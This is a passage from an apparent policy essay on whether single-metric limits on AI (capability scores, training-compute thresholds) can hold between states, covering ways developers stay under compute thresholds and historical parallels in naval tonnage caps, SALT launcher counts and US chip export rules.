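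Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component. Models score high on this component if they are good at long tasks with tools and bad at vision and mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and tool use. It had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at it. But the component is only borderline statistically significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

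Specialised systems are better evidence, because their makers deliberately ignored most abilities. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, became superhuman at it and could do nothing else. The ARC contests have produced milder cases. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper records that the winners of the 2025 contest reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model trained on artificial examples of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on the same test, and that another won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Both ran without an internet connection, so they could not use the large commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that run under tight limits on computation. The best of them now matches several frontier models on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody would expect it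 to do unrelated work such as writing a legal brief.

These systems break the correlation by raising one score on its own. A target state would want to raise every other score and leave one low, which could be harder because general models learn from text and code about every subject and pick up skills nobody set out to teach. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling robots, including on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, it beat most of the AI systems that engineers had built for controlling robots on a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. This looks like spillover, so an adversary who capped robot skills by treaty might find that a laboratory with no interest in robots had crossed the line anyway.

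Even general models may owe more to targeted training than their scores suggest. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model used the right colour for each number in the grid without being told the code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also argues that reasoning models do well only in domains where they have enough background knowledge and a checker can tell them exactly whether an answer is right. If so, a developer could keep a score low by leaving the relevant knowledge out of training and not building the checker, and the model's other skills might hardly suffer. However, the foundation wrote this in the spring, and the autumn models then learned to play games about which they had little specific knowledge.

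A third kind of evidence comes from altering models after training. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) changes trained models in controlled ways and estimates the effect on three axes of capability. As its title indicates, the changes rearrange a model's strengths and weaknesses. This does not refute a general factor, since brain injuries also damage some human abilities and spare others. But a state could get a model under a limit by damaging only some of its abilities, as long as the remaining ones are still useful.

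None of this measures how much a gain in one capability spills over into another, and the amount probably differs between pairs of capabilities. Skill at finding software flaws shares so much with ordinary programming that a state would struggle to keep one low while raising the other. Expert virology may be easier to separate, because it rests on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of training. If that guess is right, a limit on the hacking score would restrain a rival's software engineering more than a limit on the virology score would.

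Epoch AI suggests testing for a deep factor by checking whether general capability predicts scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual, on which no developer has trained. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test. In March its results favoured the contingent world, because models with high general scores failed it. Scores have since risen, but the reason is less clear. Developers may have trained on similar games, or they may have improved reasoning in general. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) suggests the latter, crediting that model's lead to strong logical reasoning. Either way, the developers were trying to remove the kind of weakness that a state avoiding a red line would try to keep.

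To measure spillover directly, an experimenter would have to give developers a limit and a reason to get around it. Two teams could start from copies of the same partly trained model, with equal computing power. One team would make its model as good as possible at planning long operations, for example. The other would do the same while keeping its model's score on a hacking test below a fixed ceiling. If the second model planned almost as well as the first, the correlation between planning and hacking would give the declaring state little protection. If its planning stopped improving as its hacking score neared the ceiling, the spillover would be real, and the gap in planning between the two models would measure how much capability was lost to the limit.

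The second team would need a large reward for success, since a half-hearted attempt would make spillover look stronger than it is. The experimenter would also have to check whether a little further training restored the hacking skill, because a state could do that training at any time. The experiment would need repeating with larger budgets, in case abilities that separate easily in a small model are harder to separate in a large one. Commercial laboratories have little reason to pay for this, since their customers do not want a model with a missing skill, but a government about to base a threat of sabotage on a single score would have much more.

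## Advancing where nothing is counted: the case of training-compute thresholds

The closest thing to such an experiment so far comes from domestic law. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set training-compute thresholds above which developers take on extra duties, and researchers have studied how AI can improve without crossing them. The stakes are much lower than with a red line, since a company above a threshold has to run safety tests and file reports, whereas a target state could lose a datacentre. But a state that wanted a single metric might well choose training compute too, because it is easy to count.

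### Why lawmakers chose compute

The thresholds are based on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the resources a developer puts into a model and how well the model performs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version in which a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, equals 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155, where C is training compute in FLOP. More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. The formula includes no measure of hacking or virology skills, so a lawmaker who relies on it is also assuming that dangerous skills improve as loss falls.

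A developer can also calculate its compute in advance, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The other, which suits many language models, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By the second method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

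Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will pass the threshold. It accepts an error of up to 30% and concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

### The thresholds in force

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The National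 Law Review notes that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change the timetable for these rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

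The US federal government also had a threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023). The order required companies to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the justification for the order was the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its threshold measured an input to training.

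### Four ways to stay below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for techniques that make a model more capable without a matching rise in its official compute count. They wrote while the American order was still in force and before the Commission issued its guidelines, which have since settled some of the questions they raised. The table lists their estimates alongside the current EU rules. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

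| Route | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed correction | In the EU count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but some rules may leave it out | Count it above 15% of the original compute | Yes |
| Reuse of existing models | Up to about 10 times | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every model that learned from one above it | Not the older model's training |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 | Yes, but with no adjustment for the saving |
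| Extra inference compute | About 2 orders of magnitude, for 2 to 3 more of inference | Add the equivalent in training compute | No |

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on selected data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos do not want regulators to pursue the tens of thousands of modified models already online. They worry about a developer who stops training just below the threshold and then resumes under another name. To distinguish this from ordinary fine-tuning, they look for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% fall as real. Under the scaling law they use, that fall takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

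The EU counts a developer's own fine-tuning from the start. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A 15% rule makes sense for a regulator who cares about general ability, but a declaring state may fear a particular skill, which can take much less compute to improve. Pistillo and Villalobos plot results for Minerva, a Google model that became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning that used less than a tenth of its original compute. A target state might need no more than that to build a better hacking model.

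The main form of reuse is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher". Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar techniques for systems that learn by trial and error. The tenfold saving is near the top of a wide range. Some of the evidence for it comes from students a tenth of their teacher's size, which may not be as good as the teacher. In the experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best students match ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Reincarnation cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 15 if the new system only has to match the old one, and by a factor of two to five if it has to be better.

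The EU's rule on distillation leaves a large gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never offers it in Europe. It uses another 10^24 FLOP to generate training examples with the teacher, then 5 × 10^24 to train a student model on them. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the examples, including discarded ones, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's official total is therefore 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, although the total compute behind it is 5.6 × 10^25. If the company publishes the examples, the 10^24 FLOP used to generate them isn't counted either. Either of the corrections in the table would bring this student under the law.

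A red line between states would presumably cover the teacher model as well, since a declaring state fears a powerful model whether or not anyone sells it. But the target state could train its student model on somebody else's teacher. Orca, a student model that Pistillo and Villalobos discuss, was trained on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A team of six built it with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. If the declaring state's own companies have the world's best models, they may end up supplying the teachers.

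Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model, and the enlarged model then learns faster than one trained from scratch. The 76% saving was on a small image model, and the same method saved 39% on BERT, an early language model. In the EU, a developer cannot train a model in two stages and declare only the second, because the Commission counts both. But expansion can still lower the total enough to keep a model under the threshold. If it halves the compute, a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 9 × 10^24.

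A treaty should not rely heavily on any of these percentages. Pistillo and Villalobos say the figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and most of the models involved were tiny by today's standards.

### When the computation moves to inference

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more each time the finished model runs. The model might write a thousand answers to the same question and keep the best, or reason for much longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. Performance usually levels off after that. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, performance keeps improving for longer, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more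 training compute.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of regulating AI by training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a rule of thumb that each extra order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, far above the threshold.

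Ord's rule has the same form as the square-root formula in the example of the state with 100 units to spend. Under his rule, a developer whose training compute is cut to a tenth can restore its model's performance by using about 27 times as much inference compute.

The exchange rates in the two papers agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both draw on a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson. That analysis was written before companies began to train models specifically to reason at length. Ord also warns that many methods reach a plateau, beyond which extra inference is wasted, though he adds that laboratories were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

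The other limit is that if every task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore doubt that many companies would use extra inference to avoid regulation.

Their objection is weaker for a government with only a few important questions. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, and one trained with 10^26 would use about 10^12. Suppose the smaller model needs 10^14 FLOP per token of finished output to match the larger one. Its training takes about 10^26 FLOP less and each token takes about 10^14 more, so it uses less compute in total until it has produced about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. An intelligence agency might never need that many, but a state that wanted to automate its research laboratories would pass that number much sooner.

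Inference is hard to include in a compute threshold because a model's inference compute can change with every request, while its training compute is fixed once training ends. A combined threshold would therefore depend on how people use the model. Ord suggests keeping the limit of 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Inference is also harder to observe from outside, because a developer can spread it over many sites, whereas a large training run works best in one datacentre.

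*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The comparison omits American state laws, but the threshold in one of them, SB 53, also concerns training and later changes to the model.

Ansari then rated twenty ways of governing inference and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. For example, AI companies count tokens to bill their customers, and a regulator could ask for those records. But none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, since that state would also control the metering.

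### Better methods and more copies

Training compute does not measure two further kinds of progress. One is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from each operation. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better methods make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. If that pace has held, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take less than 5 × 10^23 today. Without raising its official count, a company that uses 10^25 FLOP could now build a model that would have taken about 2.2 × 10^26 with 2023 methods.

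An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The threshold would then have tightened automatically as methods improved. But someone would have had to judge performance with benchmarks, which would have given up the main advantage of counting operations, and the final version of the bill returned to a fixed number.

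Over a long enough period, a cap on compute might hold the target state back less and less. Gundlach and colleagues argue that because returns to compute diminish, developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. Their analysis assumes a fixed budget in dollars, but the same equations can be applied to a fixed number of operations. If one state stays at its present training compute while another increases its own fivefold a year, and both benefit equally from better methods, the gap in loss between their models grows for nearly four years and then shrinks. Four years is a long time in an arms race, and a small gap in loss could still matter a great deal in a military contest. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own outputs instead of human text.

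The other way to advance is to run more copies of a model, which does not change its training-compute count. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Those copies can work as teams of agents that divide up a project, use software tools and check one another's results. Ansari notes that in such systems the capability lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

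Running the copies also gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly fall in the price of inference at a factor of nine, the slowest of the estimates they considered. At that rate, a state with a fixed budget could run 81 times as many agents at the same level of performance after two years, without training anything new.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. They want an easy way to pick out a few models for closer study, not a measure of danger, and they expect some mistakes. The AI Act provides ways to correct them. The Commission can place a model below 10^25 in the risky class because of its capabilities, and a company whose model is above 10^25 can argue that it does not belong there. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. Ansari, who wants rules on inference, still considers thresholds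 useful for a first selection.

Developers have not generally stayed below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed it at the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Leading companies want to sell the best models they can, and safety reports cost them far less than falling behind their competitors would.

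That is reassuring for a regulator but not for a state declaring a red line. Developers cross the EU's threshold because the consequences are minor. A red line is supposed to carry severe consequences, which would give the target state a reason to use every way around it that companies have so far had little need for.

Updating the threshold has also been slow. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had still not committed to a change.

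Whether the threshold has to rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, and the AI Act defines risky models by comparison with the most advanced ones. If the aim is instead to prevent a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. A state that drew a red line for that purpose would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would forbid something the state had previously promised to tolerate.

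### Avoidance and ordinary progress

Nearly all of this would have happened without any thresholds. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they look for better algorithms because chips are expensive. Ord links the shift towards inference with reports that larger training runs had brought disappointing gains, possibly because good training data was running out. None of these motives concerns the law, but the effect on a threshold is the same as if the developers had set out to defeat it.

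There is little evidence of deliberate avoidance, meaning that a developer chose a different method because of the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos describe loopholes that companies could use but do not name a company that has used one. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the threshold rewards providers for getting models under it without making them less dangerous. Her argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence that any provider has acted on them.

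Gupta and Reddie come closer with Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, strong Chinese models whose developers trained them on chips that complied with American export limits. These developers did adapt to a restriction, but it was on what they could buy, and they would presumably have used better chips if they could. Gupta and Reddie also describe small models that Ukraine's military runs on cheap portable computers and that are useful in war. These have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They fall far below every threshold, though nobody had to design them with a threshold in mind.

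A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would be one sign that companies were deliberately avoiding the EU's threshold, but it would be hard to detect because many developers do not publish their training compute. The Commission's 30% margin of error also means that an honest report of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could describe a model that took 1.29 × 10^25.

Timing is not much better as evidence. OpenAI announced o1, the model that began the shift towards inference, in September 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act entered into force. The dates alone might have suggested evasion, but OpenAI must have been working on the model long before, and it had ample commercial reasons to release it.

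## Single-number limits between states: warships, missile launchers and AI chips

States that limited one another's weapons had far more at stake than a company facing the AI Act's paperwork, and historians know what they built afterwards. Five naval powers capped the weight of their battleships in 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972. In 2022 Washington restricted the speed of chips companies could sell to China. In all three cases, money and engineering went into whatever the limit didn't cover, though the limits also achieved more than that suggests.

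### Battleships and the 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were drifting into a race to build battleships, which Britain in particular could not afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing to scrap much of each country's fleet. The United States would give up 30 ships that it had built or was building, Britain 23, and Japan 25, some of which had only been planned (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). The final treaty followed Hughes's tonnage figures closely.

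The treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It defined them as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns of more than 8 inches in calibre. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building new ones for ten years. The treaty measured tonnage by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, guns and stores on board but without its fuel.

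Tonnage looked like an ideal metric. Hall points out that warships are easy to measure and compare, hard to hide, and slow to build. Each government reported the dimensions of its new capital ships to the others. There were no inspections because the drafters assumed checking would be easy, according to Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *Arms Control is Getting Harder*.

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in the same proportions. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected that Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade and empire, however few its rivals had. France took a similar view. Nobody was competing in cruisers at the time, since most navies had plenty left over from the war, and the delegates did not want to risk the agreement on battleships. They therefore set no limit on the number of ships below the capital-ship class, but no such ship could exceed 10,000 tons or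 carry guns larger than 8 inches.

Under that rule, Hall writes, naval architects aimed to build the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships. He adds that the treaty limits almost entirely determined the design of the resulting heavy cruiser, which contemporaries called the "Washington" or "treaty" cruiser. The table shows how quickly the numbers grew. The 1926 figures are Hall's, and the 1928 figures come from Hansard (1928), the record of British parliamentary debates, which has no Japanese figure. The last column gives the ceilings that the three countries later agreed in London.

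| | 10,000-ton cruisers building or planned, 1926 | Built, building or proposed, November 1928 | Ceiling on heavy cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| United States | 8 | 23 | 18 |
| Japan | 10 | – | 12 |

Fifteen of the 23 American ships in 1928 existed only in a bill before the Senate, but the bill was still part of the competition with Britain and Japan. Congress had already restored three cruisers that President Coolidge tried to leave out of his budget for 1927, because those two countries were ahead.

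At the failed Geneva conference of 1927, Britain argued for small cruisers with 6-inch guns. The Admiralty said it needed 45 cruisers to protect trade directly. Twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving roughly one for every 2,500 miles of trade route. Small ships were the cheaper way to reach that number, yet Britain had spent its money on the large cruisers it wanted other countries not to build. When a member of Parliament asked in July 1930 how many cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches Britain had laid down since 1918, the answer was none (Hansard, 1930). Japan had laid down 13.

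The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that these ships were too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive against battleships. War experience did not justify the type, the article complains, but no navy could safely do without it once the conference had created it. Other navies had to respond by giving aircraft carriers heavier guns or an escort and by building larger, faster destroyers. The article concludes that the framers had raised naval spending "all along the line" without realising they were forcing a new type on everyone.

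The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to close the gap. The treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divided cruisers by the calibre of their guns. Those with guns above 6.1 inches counted as heavy, and the treaty limited both their number and their total tonnage. It also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and the London treaty extended it to ships of any size. Japan was then building a carrier, the *Ryujo*, that it had planned to keep under the old threshold.

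The new limits did change plans. Papers Past's *First Lord Explains* reports that the British navy minister told Parliament the United States had arrived at the conference planning 23 heavy cruisers and would now complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more. Britain cancelled three, and Japan stopped at twelve. By July 1930 the Americans had ten built or under construction and had funded another five, bringing the total to exactly 15, according to another answer in Hansard (1930).

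But the treaty limited the size of a light cruiser's guns, not their number. The U.S. Naval Institute noted in 1931 that a large ship with nine to twelve 6-inch guns could beat a treaty cruiser at close range, because a 6-inch gun fires two to three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch gun. Japan soon laid down the *Mogami* class, with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and replaced them with 8-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed. The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which also had fifteen guns. Britain had been building smaller cruisers in the hope that others would follow, but it too turned to large ones, Time reports in *The Commons*.

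The London treaty also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan designed a class of torpedo boats to stay within that limit and armed them so heavily that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. Avoiding a limit can be expensive, and it sometimes leaves a state with a worse weapon than it would otherwise have built.

Tonnage was also harder to check than it looked. Japan declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons, but according to Hall they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Foreign attachés could see that a ship was large but had no way to weigh it. Germany, bound by the Treaty of Versailles rather than the Washington treaty, built "pocket battleships" officially of 10,000 tons that carried much heavier guns than any treaty cruiser.

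The cap on capital ships still worked for more than a decade. Hall finds that it closely determined the size of the battle fleets, and that naval technology developed unusually slowly. A capital ship launched in 1937 did not differ radically from one completed fifteen years earlier. Heavy cruisers were poor substitutes for battleships, so navies that shifted their effort to cruisers did not regain the power they had given up. In the example with a budget of 100 units, the Washington treaty was close to the case where capability depends on the smaller of x and y. The U.S. Naval Institute also saw some benefit in the treaty cruisers, because they took up tonnage that navies could otherwise have used for ships to attack merchant vessels.

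Aircraft carriers are a partial exception. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's history, this encouraged conversions, perhaps unintentionally. Carriers had their own tonnage limit, but no treaty limited the performance of their aircraft. Carriers went on to dominate the war in the Pacific, which few delegates in 1922 could have foreseen.

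The limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice to end them. Hall attributes the breakdown partly to a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". France and Italy never accepted the London limits on smaller ships, and their shipbuilding threatened Britain in the Mediterranean. An "escalator" clause allowed Britain to exceed its own limits in response, but Britain did not use it because it feared wrecking the balance with Japan and the United States.

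### Missile launchers and the warheads on them

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union led to two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other, a five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 tubes. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 silos and 740 tubes, including those under construction. The silo figure was an American estimate because Moscow did not supply one. Either side could add tubes only by retiring older launchers, up to a total of 710 tubes for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

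The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them, since a silo takes many months to dig and a missile submarine spends years in a shipyard. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit warheads, bombers or missile accuracy.

This mattered because both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to hit several targets with separate warheads. The United States had deployed its first in 1970. They had discussed a ban that year, but the American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet one would have banned production while still permitting tests. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this as normal. It describes how limits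 can serve any combination of disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and notes that governments often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims in the name of peace.

An American submarine with sixteen Polaris missiles could attack sixteen separate targets. After the navy refitted it with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, it could attack about 160, but it still counted as sixteen launchers. The next table compares missile launchers with the Pentagon's estimates of all strategic warheads, including bombs carried by aircraft.

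| | United States, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 2,350 | about 2,350 |
| Warheads and bombs | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The number of launchers barely changed, while American warheads increased by about 60% and Soviet warheads doubled. Someone who tracked only launchers, the agreed metric, would have concluded that the arms race had stopped.

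The agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, and from enlarging a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. But increasing every dimension by 15% would increase the volume by about 52%. The two governments also never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States published a definition, but the Soviet Union did not accept it and then put a much larger missile, the SS-19, into silos that had held the SS-11. The SS-19 could carry more than three times the SS-11's payload, but each silo still counted as one launcher.

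American critics of SALT therefore preferred to measure throw-weight, the total weight of warheads, decoys and release device that a missile can send towards its target. Throw-weight limits how many warheads of a given size a missile can carry, which a count of launchers doesn't measure. The Soviet Union was well ahead by this measure. In data the two countries later exchanged for the 1991 START treaty, the Soviet SS-18 had a throw-weight of 8,800 kilograms and the American Minuteman III had 1,150.

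Throw-weight could also mislead, because it doesn't measure accuracy. A common approximation of a warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo is Y^(2/3) / CEP², where Y is the explosive yield and CEP is the radius within which half of all shots land. Halving the CEP quadruples the result, as does multiplying the yield by eight. The United States had the more accurate missiles for most of the 1970s, so it needed less throw-weight to threaten the same target.

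In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) lists the other Soviet advantages that critics of the treaties cited, including total explosive power and the ability to add warheads to existing missiles quickly. Supporters replied with American advantages, such as submarines and bombers that could survive an attack. Each side could choose a metric that supported its argument. Lebovic thinks the real disagreement was over Soviet intentions, which none of the metrics measured.

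The freeze was still useful because it capped the Soviet Union's build-up of land-based missiles, which had been faster than American analysts expected, at a time when the United States had no programme to add launchers of its own. The agreement also committed both sides not to interfere with each other's satellites. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type. Lebovic describes the worry that the Soviet Union could double or triple the capability of its land-based force once those limits ran out. The United States never ratified SALT II, and START finally limited warheads and total throw-weight as well as launchers in 1991.

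### Chips designed to fit under a threshold

The third case is a rule that one state imposed on exporters. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models. Gupta and Reddie say the aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The rule classed a chip as advanced, and required a licence for it, if it scored at least 4,800 on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The performance score was calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

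Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing either figure. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but links running at 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

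| Chip | Processing score | Link between chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 had more than three times the processing score at which the restrictions began, yet Nvidia could sell it legally. Slower links matter in training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but engineers can write software that makes better use of the links. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s and reserved part of each chip to manage communication.

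In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect threshold, so any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800 needed a licence, regardless of its interconnect. The department also added a measure called performance density, which divides the processing score by the area of the chip. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the limit, for the customer to combine. The new rules also covered some chips with lower scores if they were dense enough, and one of the lower thresholds was a processing score of 2,400.

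Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. It had about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its links were as fast and its memory was faster. The rule did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. Bandwidth matters a great deal for inference, because a chip has to read through a model's parameters each time it produces another token. With a 70-gigabyte model serving a single user, the H20 could read through the parameters at most 57 times per second and the H100 at most 48, so the H20 could write the answer slightly faster. The H100 is still far better for training and for serving many users at once, because a chip can then do many calculations for each parameter it reads.

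Officials had chosen a metric suited to training just as the industry was putting more of its computation into inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. By summer the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie record that in December it went much further and authorised sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, under another revenue-sharing arrangement. The rule that followed in January 2026 gave case-by-case review to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This finally made memory part of the metric, but the limit was well above the bandwidth of the H200, which was still the best chip licensed for sale to China in November 2026.

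In these last changes, Washington raised its own threshold so that an American company could sell more chips, and engineering at Nvidia had little to do with it. Gupta and Reddie describe a similar case, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that assigned many countries quotas of computing power. Within four months the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. A threshold that measures only a chip's speed is easy to renegotiate as a matter of trade. Gupta and Reddie argue that because officials had never defined the military harm they wanted to prevent, nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely before relaxing the limit.

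Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the threshold covered the right thing. They describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset assembled to train a model to identify the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model, like the small ones Ukraine's military uses, would need so little computing power that limits on the fastest chips would hardly affect it.

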